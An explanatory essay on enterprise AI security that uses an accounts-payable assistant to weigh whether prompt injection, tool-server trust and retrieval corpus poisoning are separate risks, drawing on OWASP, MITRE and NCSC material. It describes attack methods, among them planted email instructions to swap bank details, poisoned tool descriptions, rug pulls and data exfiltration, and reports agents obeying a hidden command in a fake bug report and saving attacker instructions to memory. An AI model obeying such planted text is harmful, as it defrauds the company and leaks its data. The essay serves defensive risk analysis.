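# Prompt injection, tool-server trust and retrieval poisoning as separate risks in enterprise AI security

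## The systems at risk and how companies treat a risk

An enterprise AI assistant is a language model that a company has connected to its own mail, software and documents. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is how it answers questions, drafts letters and chooses actions. The connections make the assistant useful, but they also put text written by outsiders into the input from which it chooses those actions. Published risk lists name three dangers here: prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend; misplaced trust in the outside programs that supply the assistant's tools; and poisoning of the documents it consults. Specialists disagree about whether these are three risks or one risk that arrives by three routes, and the answer affects who in a company has to deal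 with them.

### An accounts-payable assistant

Suppose a manufacturer keeps its books in US dollars and buys parts from suppliers abroad. Its accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers' invoices, uses an AI assistant. The assistant reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices. It records bills and schedules payments through an accounting tool that the company's own finance-systems staff run, and it converts foreign sums through a currency converter that belongs to an outside firm. It searches an internal collection of policy documents for the company's payment rules (approval limits, payment terms, the procedure for changing a supplier's bank details).

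The accounting tool and the converter each sit behind a tool server, a program that offers tools to an AI application. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls the protocol the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services.

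A clerk asks the assistant to process an €8,000 invoice from a Portuguese supplier. At an exchange rate of, say, $1.10 to the euro, the company owes $8,800, and its rules require a manager's approval for anything above $5,000.

### The context and the agent loop

A language model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so the application assembles a context for each step. The context is all the text the model gets: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the clerk's request, and any emails, passages and tool results received so far. The application converts this text into a single sequence of tokens.

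Special markers in the sequence show where one part ends and the next begins, and whether a part comes from the developer, the user or a tool. But the markers are tokens too. The model gives the developer's words more weight than a supplier's because it was trained to, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces this. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the project's contributors wrote that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. A model will usually treat an invoice as an invoice rather than as instructions, but its construction doesn't guarantee that it always will.

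The assistant is also an agent, meaning that software runs the model in a loop in which it can call tools and act on their results. For the Portuguese invoice the loop might go like this:

1. The model reads the clerk's request and asks for the supplier's email. The application fetches the email and adds its text to the context.
2. The model finds a sum in euros and chooses the currency converter, supplying the amount and the two currencies. The converter returns $8,800, and the application adds that to the context as well.
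3. The model asks for the rules on invoices of this size. The application searches the policy documents and adds the passages that match best.
4. One passage sets the $5,000 limit, so the model calls the accounting tool to record the bill and hold it for a manager's approval.
5. The accounting tool returns a confirmation. The model writes the clerk a short summary and the loop ends.

The model chose each step based on what was in its context at that moment, rather than following a sequence someone at the company had written in advance. This lets the assistant handle an invoice in dollars, a duplicate bill or a missing order number, but it also means that a stray sentence can change what the assistant does. By step 4, when the assistant accesses the company's accounts, the context contains text from a supplier, an outside firm and whoever wrote the policy documents, as well as instructions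 from the developer and the clerk.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, divides the work of connecting tools among three roles. The host is the application that people use, in this case the assistant. It deals with the language model, keeps the conversation and controls permissions. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that communicates only with that server. The server offers the tools, and can run on the clerk's own computer or across the internet. The accounts-payable assistant is therefore one host with two clients, one for the accounting server and one for the converter. In this example, the mailbox and the document search are parts of the host.

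The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version of the protocol on 28 July. It makes every request self-contained, so the client and server no longer open a session first. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the steps of a tool call. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and a formal specification of its inputs. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and inputs. The server returns a result, which the client passes back to the model. The server can also reply that it needs something more, such as a missing detail from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

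According to an introductory page of the Model Context Protocol documentation, a tool's description explains what the tool does and when to use it. In the converter's description, the outside firm might tell the model to use the tool for any invoice in a currency other than dollars, so the text guides the model as well as documenting the tool. The firm can also rewrite the description later. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and lets the server notify clients to fetch the new list. So the description that somebody at the company looked over at installation may differ from the one in the model's context a month later.

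Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should be unable to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The converter should receive only the amount and two currencies it needs, while the email, the bank details and the payment rules stay with the host. This separation doesn't limit what the model reads, because the host combines the tools of all its servers into one registry for the model. The converter's description and results are in the same context as the accounting tool's, so the model can read text from one tool and then call the other.

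For that reason, it makes little sense to ask how dangerous a tool is by itself. A currency converter used alone could at worst give a wrong figure, but in a session with a tool that pays bills, the converter's text might influence a payment. The Model Context Protocol post also concludes that the level of risk depends on the session's particular mix of servers, and it notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers.

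### How the assistant finds a payment rule

The document search in step 3 is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages relevant to a question in a document collection, called the corpus, and gives them to the model along with the question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process from the source documents through indexing, retrieval and the assembly of the context to the model's answer and its delivery.

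Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits each policy document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A second, smaller model then converts each passage into an embedding, a vector (a list of commonly several hundred numbers) that represents the passage's meaning. The model is trained to give texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions.

When a question comes in, the system converts it into a vector as well and compares it with every stored passage. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, give the score in its general form. In slightly simplified notation, for a question q and a document d,

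s(q, d) = sim( f(q), g(d) )

where f converts questions into vectors, g converts documents, and sim measures how alike two vectors are. A common choice for sim is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then gives the model the k passages with the highest scores, called the "top k".

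In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the clerk's question about approving an $8,800 invoice has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A passage on approval limits has the vector (0.6, 0.8), one on payment terms (1, 0) and one on travel expenses (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Compared with the question, the passage on approval limits scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the one on payment terms 0.80 and the one on travel expenses 0.60. With k = 2, the model receives only the passages on approval limits and payment terms.

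The score measures how well a passage fits the question. It does not depend on who wrote the passage, when it was written or whether it is true. If the collection holds both last year's approval rule and this year's, the two will score almost the same, and the old one may well rank higher. Splitting documents into passages can add to the problem, because a heading that marks a rule as withdrawn may end up in a different passage from the rule. Some systems add a second ranking step or use dates and other labels to narrow the search. The basic design has no such check, and Munir and colleagues describe a RAG system of this kind as one that trusts retrieved evidence by default. The chosen passages then join the supplier's email and the converter's answer in the single stream of tokens.

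### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that should not trust each other equally. The NSA paper places these boundaries between agents, plugins, models and end users, and puts them in different trust zones, each with its own assumptions. The accounts-payable assistant has the following boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who controls what crosses |
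|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' mail to host | Messages, invoices, attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Converter to host | Tool description, converted sums, error messages | The outside firm |
| Document collection to host | Retrieved passages | Every employee with editing rights |
| Clerk to host | Requests | The clerk |
| Host to accounting server | Instructions to record, change or pay | The model, under the influence of everything above |

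Data also crosses the boundary with the converter in the other direction, because the assistant sends out the company's figures each time it asks for a rate. In the last row, unlike the others, the text that crosses the boundary comes from the company's own system. The accounting server receives a well-formed call with valid credentials from the company's assistant. The server has no access to the assistant's context, so it cannot determine which sentence there led to the call.

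Computer scientists call a component in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler replaced the billing records with debugging output.

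The code that wrote the output had been correct when it was written, and Hardy refused to blame it. The trouble began when the operators gave the compiler permission to write to its directory. From then on, the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

The assistant also works for more than one party. The company has given it standing rights in the accounting system, while a supplier may only send an invoice and ask for payment. If a supplier's text leads the assistant to change bank details in that system, the supplier has in effect used the company's rights. The parallel with Hardy's compiler is close but incomplete. The compiler treated a file name as a file name, as its programmers intended, and the only confusion was about whose permission applied. The assistant's confusion starts earlier,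 with whether a sentence in an email is material to process or an order to carry out.

In the example, harm could come from each of the three outside sources:

- An email could contain a planted instruction, one that an attacker has placed in content the model will read, and lead the assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's.
- The currency converter's tool server could return false rates, or carry a tool description that induces the model to hand over confidential invoice data with each request.
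- A policy document that someone has altered could give a false approval limit, and the assistant would then release payments that a manager should have seen.

The email is an indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in content the model reads, whereas in a direct injection the user types it. Tool poisoning is hiding harmful instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. Corpus poisoning is adding or altering documents so that a RAG system retrieves them and gives wrong or harmful answers.

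### Risk registers, owners and treatment

Companies record an AI assistant's risks in the risk register, the running record of known risks that they kept long before they had AI assistants. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a template. Each row describes one risk and gives its category, likelihood, impact, chosen response, the cost of that response, an owner and a current status. The description should cover the threat, the asset, the method and the result. A description for the assistant might be: "An attacker sends an email with a planted instruction, the assistant changes a supplier's bank details in the accounting system, and the company pays the attacker."

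A company can rank its risks by exposure, which combines likelihood and impact. In money terms, exposure is the loss multiplied by the probability that it occurs. If the company guessed that it had a one in ten chance each year of losing $60,000 in this way, its exposure would be $6,000 a year. These figures are invented for illustration, but a company's own estimates for a new kind of system may not be much more reliable. Many organisations settle for ratings of "low", "moderate" and "high" instead.

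The risk owner is the person or office that answers for keeping the risk within the limits the organisation has set. Someone else may do the daily work of managing it. The owner has four options, and the sample register that Quinn and colleagues fill in for an imaginary organisation illustrates three of them:

- To accept a risk is to live with it and keep watching. The imaginary organisation accepts that someone may steal a computer from the reception area, at a cost of nothing.
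- To share a risk is to pass part of the consequences to another party. The organisation spends $125,000 on insurance against a natural disaster that cuts its communications.
- To reduce a risk is to apply controls that make it less likely or less damaging. The organisation spends $275,000 on encryption, tracking and backups in case an employee loses a laptop with digital designs on it.
- To avoid a risk is to make sure that it cannot occur, usually by giving up the activity that creates it. The manufacturer could disconnect the currency converter and have the clerk look up exchange rates by hand.

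Quinn and colleagues call the second and third options "transfer" and "mitigate"; other definitions that NIST collects list both sharing and transferring. Sharing or transferring a risk has limits, since an insurer can refund a stolen payment but cannot restore the confidence of the supplier who went unpaid. If the company avoids a risk, it loses whatever the activity was worth, which for an assistant is mostly the time it saves the clerk.

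A treatment plan records how the organisation will avoid, reduce, share or accept a risk, along with the controls it will use, an owner and dates. US federal agencies keep a similar document for each system, listing tasks, required resources, milestones and scheduled completion dates. ISACA, the professional association for IT governance and audit, advises companies in *Five Key Considerations When Developing Information Security Risk Treatment Plans* to also record how they identified and assessed the risk and why they chose the treatment. Formal standards also set requirements for these plans.

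Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Encryption stops a stranger from reading the designs on the lost laptop, but the company still has to buy another laptop and loses any work done since the last backup. The owner compares the residual risk with the organisation's tolerance. If it is too large, the owner can add controls or look for a way to avoid the risk altogether. Otherwise, the organisation accepts it, ideally in writing. A useful estimate of residual risk depends on knowing how well the controls work, which is disputed for AI assistants.

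The register template also has a category column, so that a company can consolidate entries with a common theme. A risk class in this sense is a named group of risks that an organisation assesses, assigns to an owner and treats together. The grouping can therefore affect who owns a risk. In a second sample register by Quinn and colleagues, the head of procurement owns the risk of a security failure at an outside partner, while the chief information security officer owns the risk that attackers trick employees into letting them in. A company that regards the currency converter as a supplier would assign that row to procurement. If it regards the converter's text as one more place where an attacker can plant instructions, it would group the row with the supplier emails and assign it to the security officer. The policy documents could go to either of them, or to the finance staff, who write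 the rules and would be the first to notice a wrong one.

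## The case for three separate risk classes

The practical argument for giving each risk its own row in the register is that the supplier's email, the converter's server and the policy collection are open to different attackers, and different people in the company can repair them. Repairing one leaves the other two as vulnerable as before. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, applies the same reasoning to narrower categories. It calls a broad category such as prompt injection "operationally insufficient" when different attacks need different countermeasures. Publishers of security lists have mostly followed this reasoning, though none of the main lists consists of exactly these three classes.

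### How the names arose

Prompt injection is the oldest of the three names. The programmer Simon Willison coined it in September 2022 after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. The following year the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its ranked list of weaknesses in web applications, published a similar list for language-model applications and put prompt injection first. It has stayed first in both later editions. However, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) that it would not make the latest top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents.

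OWASP's first list, in 2023, had a separate entry for tools, the seventh, called "insecure plugin design" after the plugins then in use. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the 2025 edition, which OWASP dated 18 November 2024, split that entry in two. What a tool may do now falls under "excessive agency", and where it comes from falls under "supply chain". MCP appeared that same month, so the separate entry disappeared just as outside tools were about to become much easier to connect.

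The 2025 edition also added an entry on retrieval systems. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* groups corpus poisoning with four dissimilar risks: unauthorised access to embeddings, leaks and contradictions between data from different sources, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding, and unwanted changes in the model's manner, such as a less sympathetic tone.

Two more lists followed. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a top ten for agentic applications, which includes agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, supply-chain compromise, and memory and context poisoning. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, said that agents reveal "a different class of threats". According to Respan, the language-model list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agentic list applies once the model acts through tools and carries memory between sessions.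 The accounts-payable assistant is a component of a larger system and also acts through tools, so the company would need both lists.

OWASP's MCP Top 10 comes closest to making tool-server trust its own class. It has separate entries for tool poisoning (third), tampering with software dependencies (fourth), prompt injection (sixth) and "shadow" servers that staff set up without approval (ninth). It is also the least settled of the lists. OWASP still described it as a beta release in late November 2026, though its entries are labelled 2025.

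OWASP (2026) published its current language-model list on 3 August and kept the earlier divisions. According to SC Media, prompt injection ranks first, supply chain fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Respan reports that OWASP decided against adding categories because thin ones would have split up the list without improving it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American research non-profit, added prompt injection in October 2023, RAG poisoning in March 2025 and the poisoning of agents' tools in March 2026. But a technique is a step in an attack, and one attack may use several, so three entries in ATLAS don't by themselves show that there are three separate risks.

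NIST's categories are coarser. Its 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, lists twelve broad risks. It discusses prompt injection and the poisoning of training data together under "information security", and outside components under "value chain and component integration". An appendix to OWASP's 2026 edition maps all ten entries to this profile and to NIST's general framework for AI risk, as Cyber Security News reported in *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. A company that built its risk register only from the NIST profile might well end up with two rows, one for attacks on the assistant and one for its suppliers.

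### The three classes side by side

| | Prompt injection | Tool-server trust | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Any text the model reads, such as a user's message, an email or a web page | The server's code, tool descriptions and results | A document in the collection that the system indexes |
| Access the attacker needs | A way to put text in front of the model, such as the address of the invoice mailbox | Control of a server that the company connects to, by running it, breaking into it or imitating another | The ability to add or edit a document in an indexed source |
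| How long the attack persists | Usually one task or conversation; longer if the text gets into a memory or another store | As long as the server stays connected | Until someone removes the document from the index |
| Owner of the weak point | The team that builds and runs the assistant | Whoever approves suppliers and connections | Whoever keeps the documents, here the finance staff |
| Harm possible without a planted instruction | None, by definition | Theft of the data the server receives, false results, hidden actions | False answers, and decisions based on them |
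| Control that acts on the cause | Making the model tell instructions from data, which nobody can yet guarantee | Vetting the server, fixing its version, checking every change | Restricting who may edit, checking sources before indexing |

For the accounts-payable assistant, the attacks require very different levels of access. A fraudster needs only an email address to send it an invoice, but would need an employee's account or help to alter a payment policy. The difference depends on the system. Trail of Bits, in *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), notes that people want RAG systems to search websites, comments and user-supplied documents. Anyone who can post a comment can then add to the corpus, so poisoning takes no more access than injection. Trail of Bits also notes that many of these collections are small and therefore take little effort to poison.

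The three classes differ less clearly in persistence than the table suggests. MITRE has an entry for planting text in an agent's memory, where it can affect later conversations. Respan describes an injection that writes itself into a document collection and taints every session that reads from it, which makes the attack both injection and corpus poisoning. MITRE also warns that installed copies of a bad tool may keep misbehaving after the package is removed from the public registry.

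The row on harm without a planted instruction is the main support for treating the three risks separately, because it concerns how the attacks work. The other rows describe circumstances that vary from company to company.

### If a model never obeyed planted instructions

Nobody has a model that follows only the legitimate instructions of its developer and user and treats everything else it reads purely as information. Imagining one shows which risks would disappear if models no longer followed instructions from other sources.

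Prompt injection would disappear completely if an assistant only reported or ignored instructions in the content it read, such as an email telling it to replace a supplier's bank details. Invoice fraud, which predates AI assistants, would remain because a criminal could still send a convincing bill for parts that nobody ordered.

The converter's owner could still cheat. When the assistant asks for €8,000 in dollars, the server could return $9,680 instead of $8,800, and the company would overpay by $880. The server could also log every amount it receives, and its owner could sell a record of the company's foreign purchases. MITRE calls hidden behaviour in a tool's code "implementation poisoning" and states that the attack "does not require the model to interpret or follow malicious instructions". Its example is an email tool that sends the requested message and secretly copies the attacker.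 MITRE marks the technique as "realized", meaning that it has been used in real attacks, and cites a malicious tool server for the Postmark email service.

The policy collection would be just as exposed. If someone changes the approval limit in the relevant passage from $5,000 to $50,000, the passage is still about approval limits, so its vector hardly changes and the search still ranks it first. The assistant then pays the $8,800 invoice without asking a manager, and it hasn't disobeyed any instruction. A careful clerk relying on the same document would do the same. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks on the document collection "knowledge corruption", which fits this case better than "injection" because the altered document contains no orders.

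Trail of Bits argues that any sufficiently useful RAG system will index some such documents. The firm bases this on undecidability results (proofs that no algorithm can answer certain questions correctly in every case), which it takes to mean that no program can flawlessly tell whether a forum post is misleading. This is too strong for the accounts-payable case, because the proofs don't rule out a good but imperfect detector, and the manufacturer can restrict editing of its policy folder to two people. Still, better instruction-following wouldn't help a model tell from the passage alone whether the limit really is $50,000.

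The test also works in reverse: honest tool servers and an accurate policy collection would do nothing about an instruction in a supplier's email.

Tool descriptions fit the test less well, since a model has to act on them to use tools at all. If the converter's description includes an instruction to put the supplier's name in every request, even the imaginary model might comply, because the company approved the description along with the tool. Whether that instruction counts as planted depends on how much authority the company meant to give the description. The test therefore clearly separates a server's hidden code from prompt injection, but not the server's tool descriptions.

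The case for separating prompt injection from the other two risks is stronger than the case for separating those two from each other. A false exchange rate, a false approval limit and the fake invoice all do the same kind of damage, since in each case the assistant acts on something untrue. Sorted only by mechanism, the risks that remain after injection is removed are false information, which can arrive by any route, and a server's misuse of the data and requests it receives. To justify one class for tool servers and another for the corpus, a supporter also has to use the table's other criteria, which are who had access, how long the attack lasts and who can repair the damage.

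### Where the lists draw the lines

The altered approval limit is hard to classify. OWASP's 2026 list has no single entry for corpus poisoning, and the example fits two of its categories: data and model poisoning, which according to Respan now extends to retrieval, and vector and embedding weaknesses, where SC Media includes poisoned retrieval results. Because the assistant is an agent, memory and context poisoning from the agentic list could also apply. MITRE has a closer match in RAG poisoning, but its entry on poisoning the data behind an agent's tools also mentions knowledge bases and search indexes.

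Some of the entries also count planted instructions as poisoning. MITRE's definition of RAG poisoning covers both false information and prompt injections. In 2025, OWASP illustrated data poisoning with a job applicant who hides white text in a résumé telling the model to recommend them. This is a prompt injection, and it would fail against a model that never obeyed planted instructions.

Respan's summary of the 2026 edition distinguishes vector weaknesses from prompt injection more firmly, on the grounds that they exploit the mechanics of similarity search. It adds that many of them work on content without any instructions. But its examples are the reconstruction of text from embeddings, the retrieval of another customer's documents and missing access controls, which are all ways for information to leak. They show that retrieval has its own risks, though they do little to show that poisoning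 is one of them.

The scope of prompt injection also depends on how it is defined. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP defines it as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Read literally, this includes the false approval limit, because no developer intended the assistant to pay invoices under a forged rule. The case for separate classes requires the narrower definition, which covers only cases where the model follows an instruction.

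The lists define tool poisoning differently. Since July 2026, MITRE's entry has distinguished between poison in a tool's definition, in its code and in the responses it gives while running. MITRE treats bad data that an uncompromised tool passes on separately. If the converter's owner puts an instruction in an error message, that is tool poisoning. If an uncompromised email tool fetches the same sentence from a supplier's message, that is indirect prompt injection. The distinction helps incident responders decide whether to disconnect the server or look for the sender. OWASP's MCP list is vaguer and defines tool poisoning as the compromise of tools, plugins "or their outputs".

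### Why stop at three?

If risks that need different countermeasures belong in separate classes, three classes may be too few. Shen and colleagues applied that rule to the whole of MCP and arrived at 38 threats. They examined four layers of the protocol (the user's side, the client, the messages and the server) and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each. They compared the candidate threats with the OWASP lists and with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. They merged candidates that shared a root cause and an attack surface, and split those that had different mechanisms or needed different mitigations. They kept only threats for which they found evidence of a successful attack in a laboratory or in production.

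They then sorted the 38 into five groups, mainly by remedy:

| Group | Threats | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | 6 | Hidden instructions in a tool's description | Checking and cleaning what servers publish about their tools |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | 6 | Instructions in outside data that a tool fetches | Isolating outside content within the host |
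| Identity, trust and supply chain | 12 | A server that changes its tools after approval | Signed definitions and packages, proof of identity, secure coding |
| Access control and logic drift | 8 | Users who approve requests without reading them | Enforced policies and limits while the agent runs |
| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | 6 | An agent that combines harmless facts into a sensitive one | Monitoring of data flows, quotas |

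Under this scheme, trust in tool servers is at least two risk classes. Someone has to read a poisoned description to catch it, whereas a digital signature can reveal that a server has changed a description since it was approved. Shen and colleagues complain that this kind of change, known as a "rug pull", fits several categories in OWASP's agentic list but none exactly.

The 38 are less firm than the method suggests. Resource content poisoning consists of instructions embedded in files and pages that tools return, and indirect prompt injection consists of instructions embedded in outside data that the agent reads through tools. These definitions are nearly the same, so the merging rule should probably have joined them. Instead they are in different groups, and the main remedy for the first group, cleaning up tool descriptions, would not remove instructions from a fetched page. None of the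 38 covers a document that is simply false. This is natural in a study of a protocol, but it omits the best example of corpus poisoning as a separate risk.

A risk register can be less detailed than an engineer's checklist. Thirty-eight rows for one assistant would mostly repeat the same few owners. A workable rule is to split a class only when that changes the owner or the plan. Poisoned descriptions and rug pulls both belong to whoever approves tool servers, and one plan can cover reading the descriptions and checking them for changes. Other risks among the 38, such as stolen credentials and missing logs, probably have rows already, because companies faced them before they had AI assistants. The altered approval limit needs a separate row because someone in finance has to notice it.

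By that rule, three risk classes are reasonable for the manufacturer, which has a security officer, a head of procurement and a finance department. In a firm of twenty people, one person may do all three jobs, so only differences in the work would justify separate rows.

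## The case that all three are one flaw

Suppose the accounts-payable assistant receives an order to replace a supplier's bank details. The order could arrive in an email, in the currency converter's tool description or in a passage from the policy documents. A company with three rows in its risk register would have a different person investigate each case. On this view, though, the rows list three routes to one flaw, because the model receives the same sentence in the same stream of tokens each time, and if the assistant acts on it, the same thing has gone wrong.

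### What a database can do and a model cannot

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, begins with a weakness that programmers have mostly learned to fix. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the clerk searches the supplier list for the payment terms of a firm called O'Brien, and a carelessly written program pastes that name into a command:

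`SELECT terms FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe in "O'Brien" as a closing quotation mark. It reads the name as "O", tries to read "Brien" as the next part of the command, and returns an error. This error is accidental, but an attacker could choose text so that the part after the quotation mark runs as a command, which is called SQL injection.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately:

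`SELECT terms FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses the command without the name, then compares whatever fills the placeholder with the names on its list. Even if a supplier registered under a name that was itself a database command, the search would only look for a supplier with that name.

David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. The security company Malwarebytes dates the first documented attack to 1998 and notes that attacks still occur because some programmers don't use the remedy.

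From there, David C's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An injection attack succeeds when a system executes data as an instruction.
2. The lasting remedies enforce a separation between the two. A database can do this because running a command and comparing a value are different operations.
3. A language model has only one operation, which is to predict the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it.
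4. A developer therefore has nothing like the placeholder to use. Filters, special training and markers around outside text all try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy, and companies should plan for some attacks to succeed.

The third step is less rigorous than the others. Next-token prediction describes what a model produces, and an engineer could in principle build a network that received instructions and data through separate inputs and still produced one token at a time. It is harder to say whether such a network would keep them apart internally, because the data has to influence the answer somehow. The argument does show that current models don't guarantee this separation, but it doesn't estimate how often a well-trained model will fail. David C cautiously calls the conclusion "very possible" rather than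 proven.

The post recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead of as a database with a bug. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed. The operators at Tymshare could have changed Hardy's compiler so that it used only the user's permissions for any file the user named. The same fix isn't available for a language model because it can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following, and David C calls the model "inherently confusable".

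### Why emails, tool descriptions and documents look alike

If the flaw lies in how the model reads text, the label on that text matters little. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviews attacks disclosed by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and observes that every one starts by exposing a model to untrusted content, such as a web page, a bug report or an automated chat message.

Some attacks are hard to assign to just one of the three classes. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Agentjacking* described a fake bug report planted in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Coding agents (assistants that write and run programs) fetched the report through MCP and followed a command hidden in it. Tenet, which ran the test, put the success rate at 85%. The text came from an outsider, passed through a legitimate tool connection and sat in a store of records that the agent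 consulted. Someone keeping a risk register with a row for each class would have some reason to list the attack in every row, whereas someone who treats the three as one flaw would not have to choose.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Holders of this view don't expect anyone to fix the model, so they focus on what it can do once it has gone wrong. David C suggests judging a system by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. For the manufacturer, that means imagining a fraudster logged in to the accounting system with the assistant's rights. If the company removes the assistant's right to change bank details, a planted instruction to change them fails whether it came by email, in a tool description or in a policy document, whereas a filter on incoming email would cover only the first.

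Filters are also weak against persistent attackers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If a filter stopped 95% of malicious emails and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent twenty would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from failures, though as David C points out, a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the attempts before one works.

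Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, an agent is at risk of data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant text that makes such an agent fetch the data and send it. GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to its code-hosting site, once combined all three in a single tool. It could read public comments that anyone might write, open private code and publish the result where an outsider could see it.

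The accounts-payable assistant also has the trifecta. It holds private invoices, and the converter supplies the other two elements, because an outsider wrote its description and every request to it sends data outside the company.

Willison lists seventeen cases of this kind between 2023 and 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes are good practical support for the one-flaw view because they worked without making the model any better at ignoring planted instructions. But the vendors could make them only in products they controlled, and a company that combines tools from several MCP servers can put the three elements back together itself.

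The trifecta is narrower than prompt injection. An email that makes the assistant replace bank details does its damage inside the accounting system, without any data having to leave. A rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista covers this case as well. As David C quotes it, when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level. A supplier may send an invoice and ask for payment, so an assistant that has read a supplier's email may do only those things. After reading the converter's text, it would have only the converter firm's rights, and after reading a policy document, only those of the employees who can edit it. The rule depends on who could have written the text, not on whether it was an email, a description or a document.

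Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from doing its job. When it records a bill, its context already contains a supplier's email, and no supplier has the right to enter anything in the company's books. The manufacturer would have to split the system so that the part that reads email has no rights in the accounts. David C accepts that this kind of scrutiny will rule out some uses. The post suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. In risk-register terms, the company would then be avoiding the risk.

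### Four attacks in July 2026

The idea of a single flaw has spread beyond specialists. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) attributes four pieces of security research from July to one underlying problem:

- Manifold Security found that any browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's mail and documents. The extension forged a click, and the assistant's software never checked whether a person had made it.
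- A research team sent an email to an agent that keeps notes between conversations. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user.
- Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep altered a freely downloadable model so that it wrote code with a hidden weakness. It took about an hour and less than £75.
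- PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. In six weeks, 931 of them changed, and vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions.

These cases fit the NCSC argument less well than the headline suggests. The Next Web writes that in each case "the model behaves" and the failure lies in what surrounds it, whereas David C puts the flaw in the model. Only the email is clearly a prompt injection in his sense, and there the model did misbehave, by storing an outsider's instructions as its own notes. The forged click is an ordinary confused deputy, which Anthropic could fix by having the software check that the click is real. Semgrep's altered model needed no planted text in its context. PromptArmor measured change rather than carrying out an attack, although a rewritten description is certainly text that a model may follow.

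The four cases support the claim that the three risks share a remedy more than the claim that they share a flaw. Tighter limits on what an agent may read, remember and send would have reduced the harm from the forged click and the planted memory, and would make a changed connector less dangerous. They would do little about Semgrep's model, because it is meant to write code, which someone would still have to check.

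### A planted file that added a tool server

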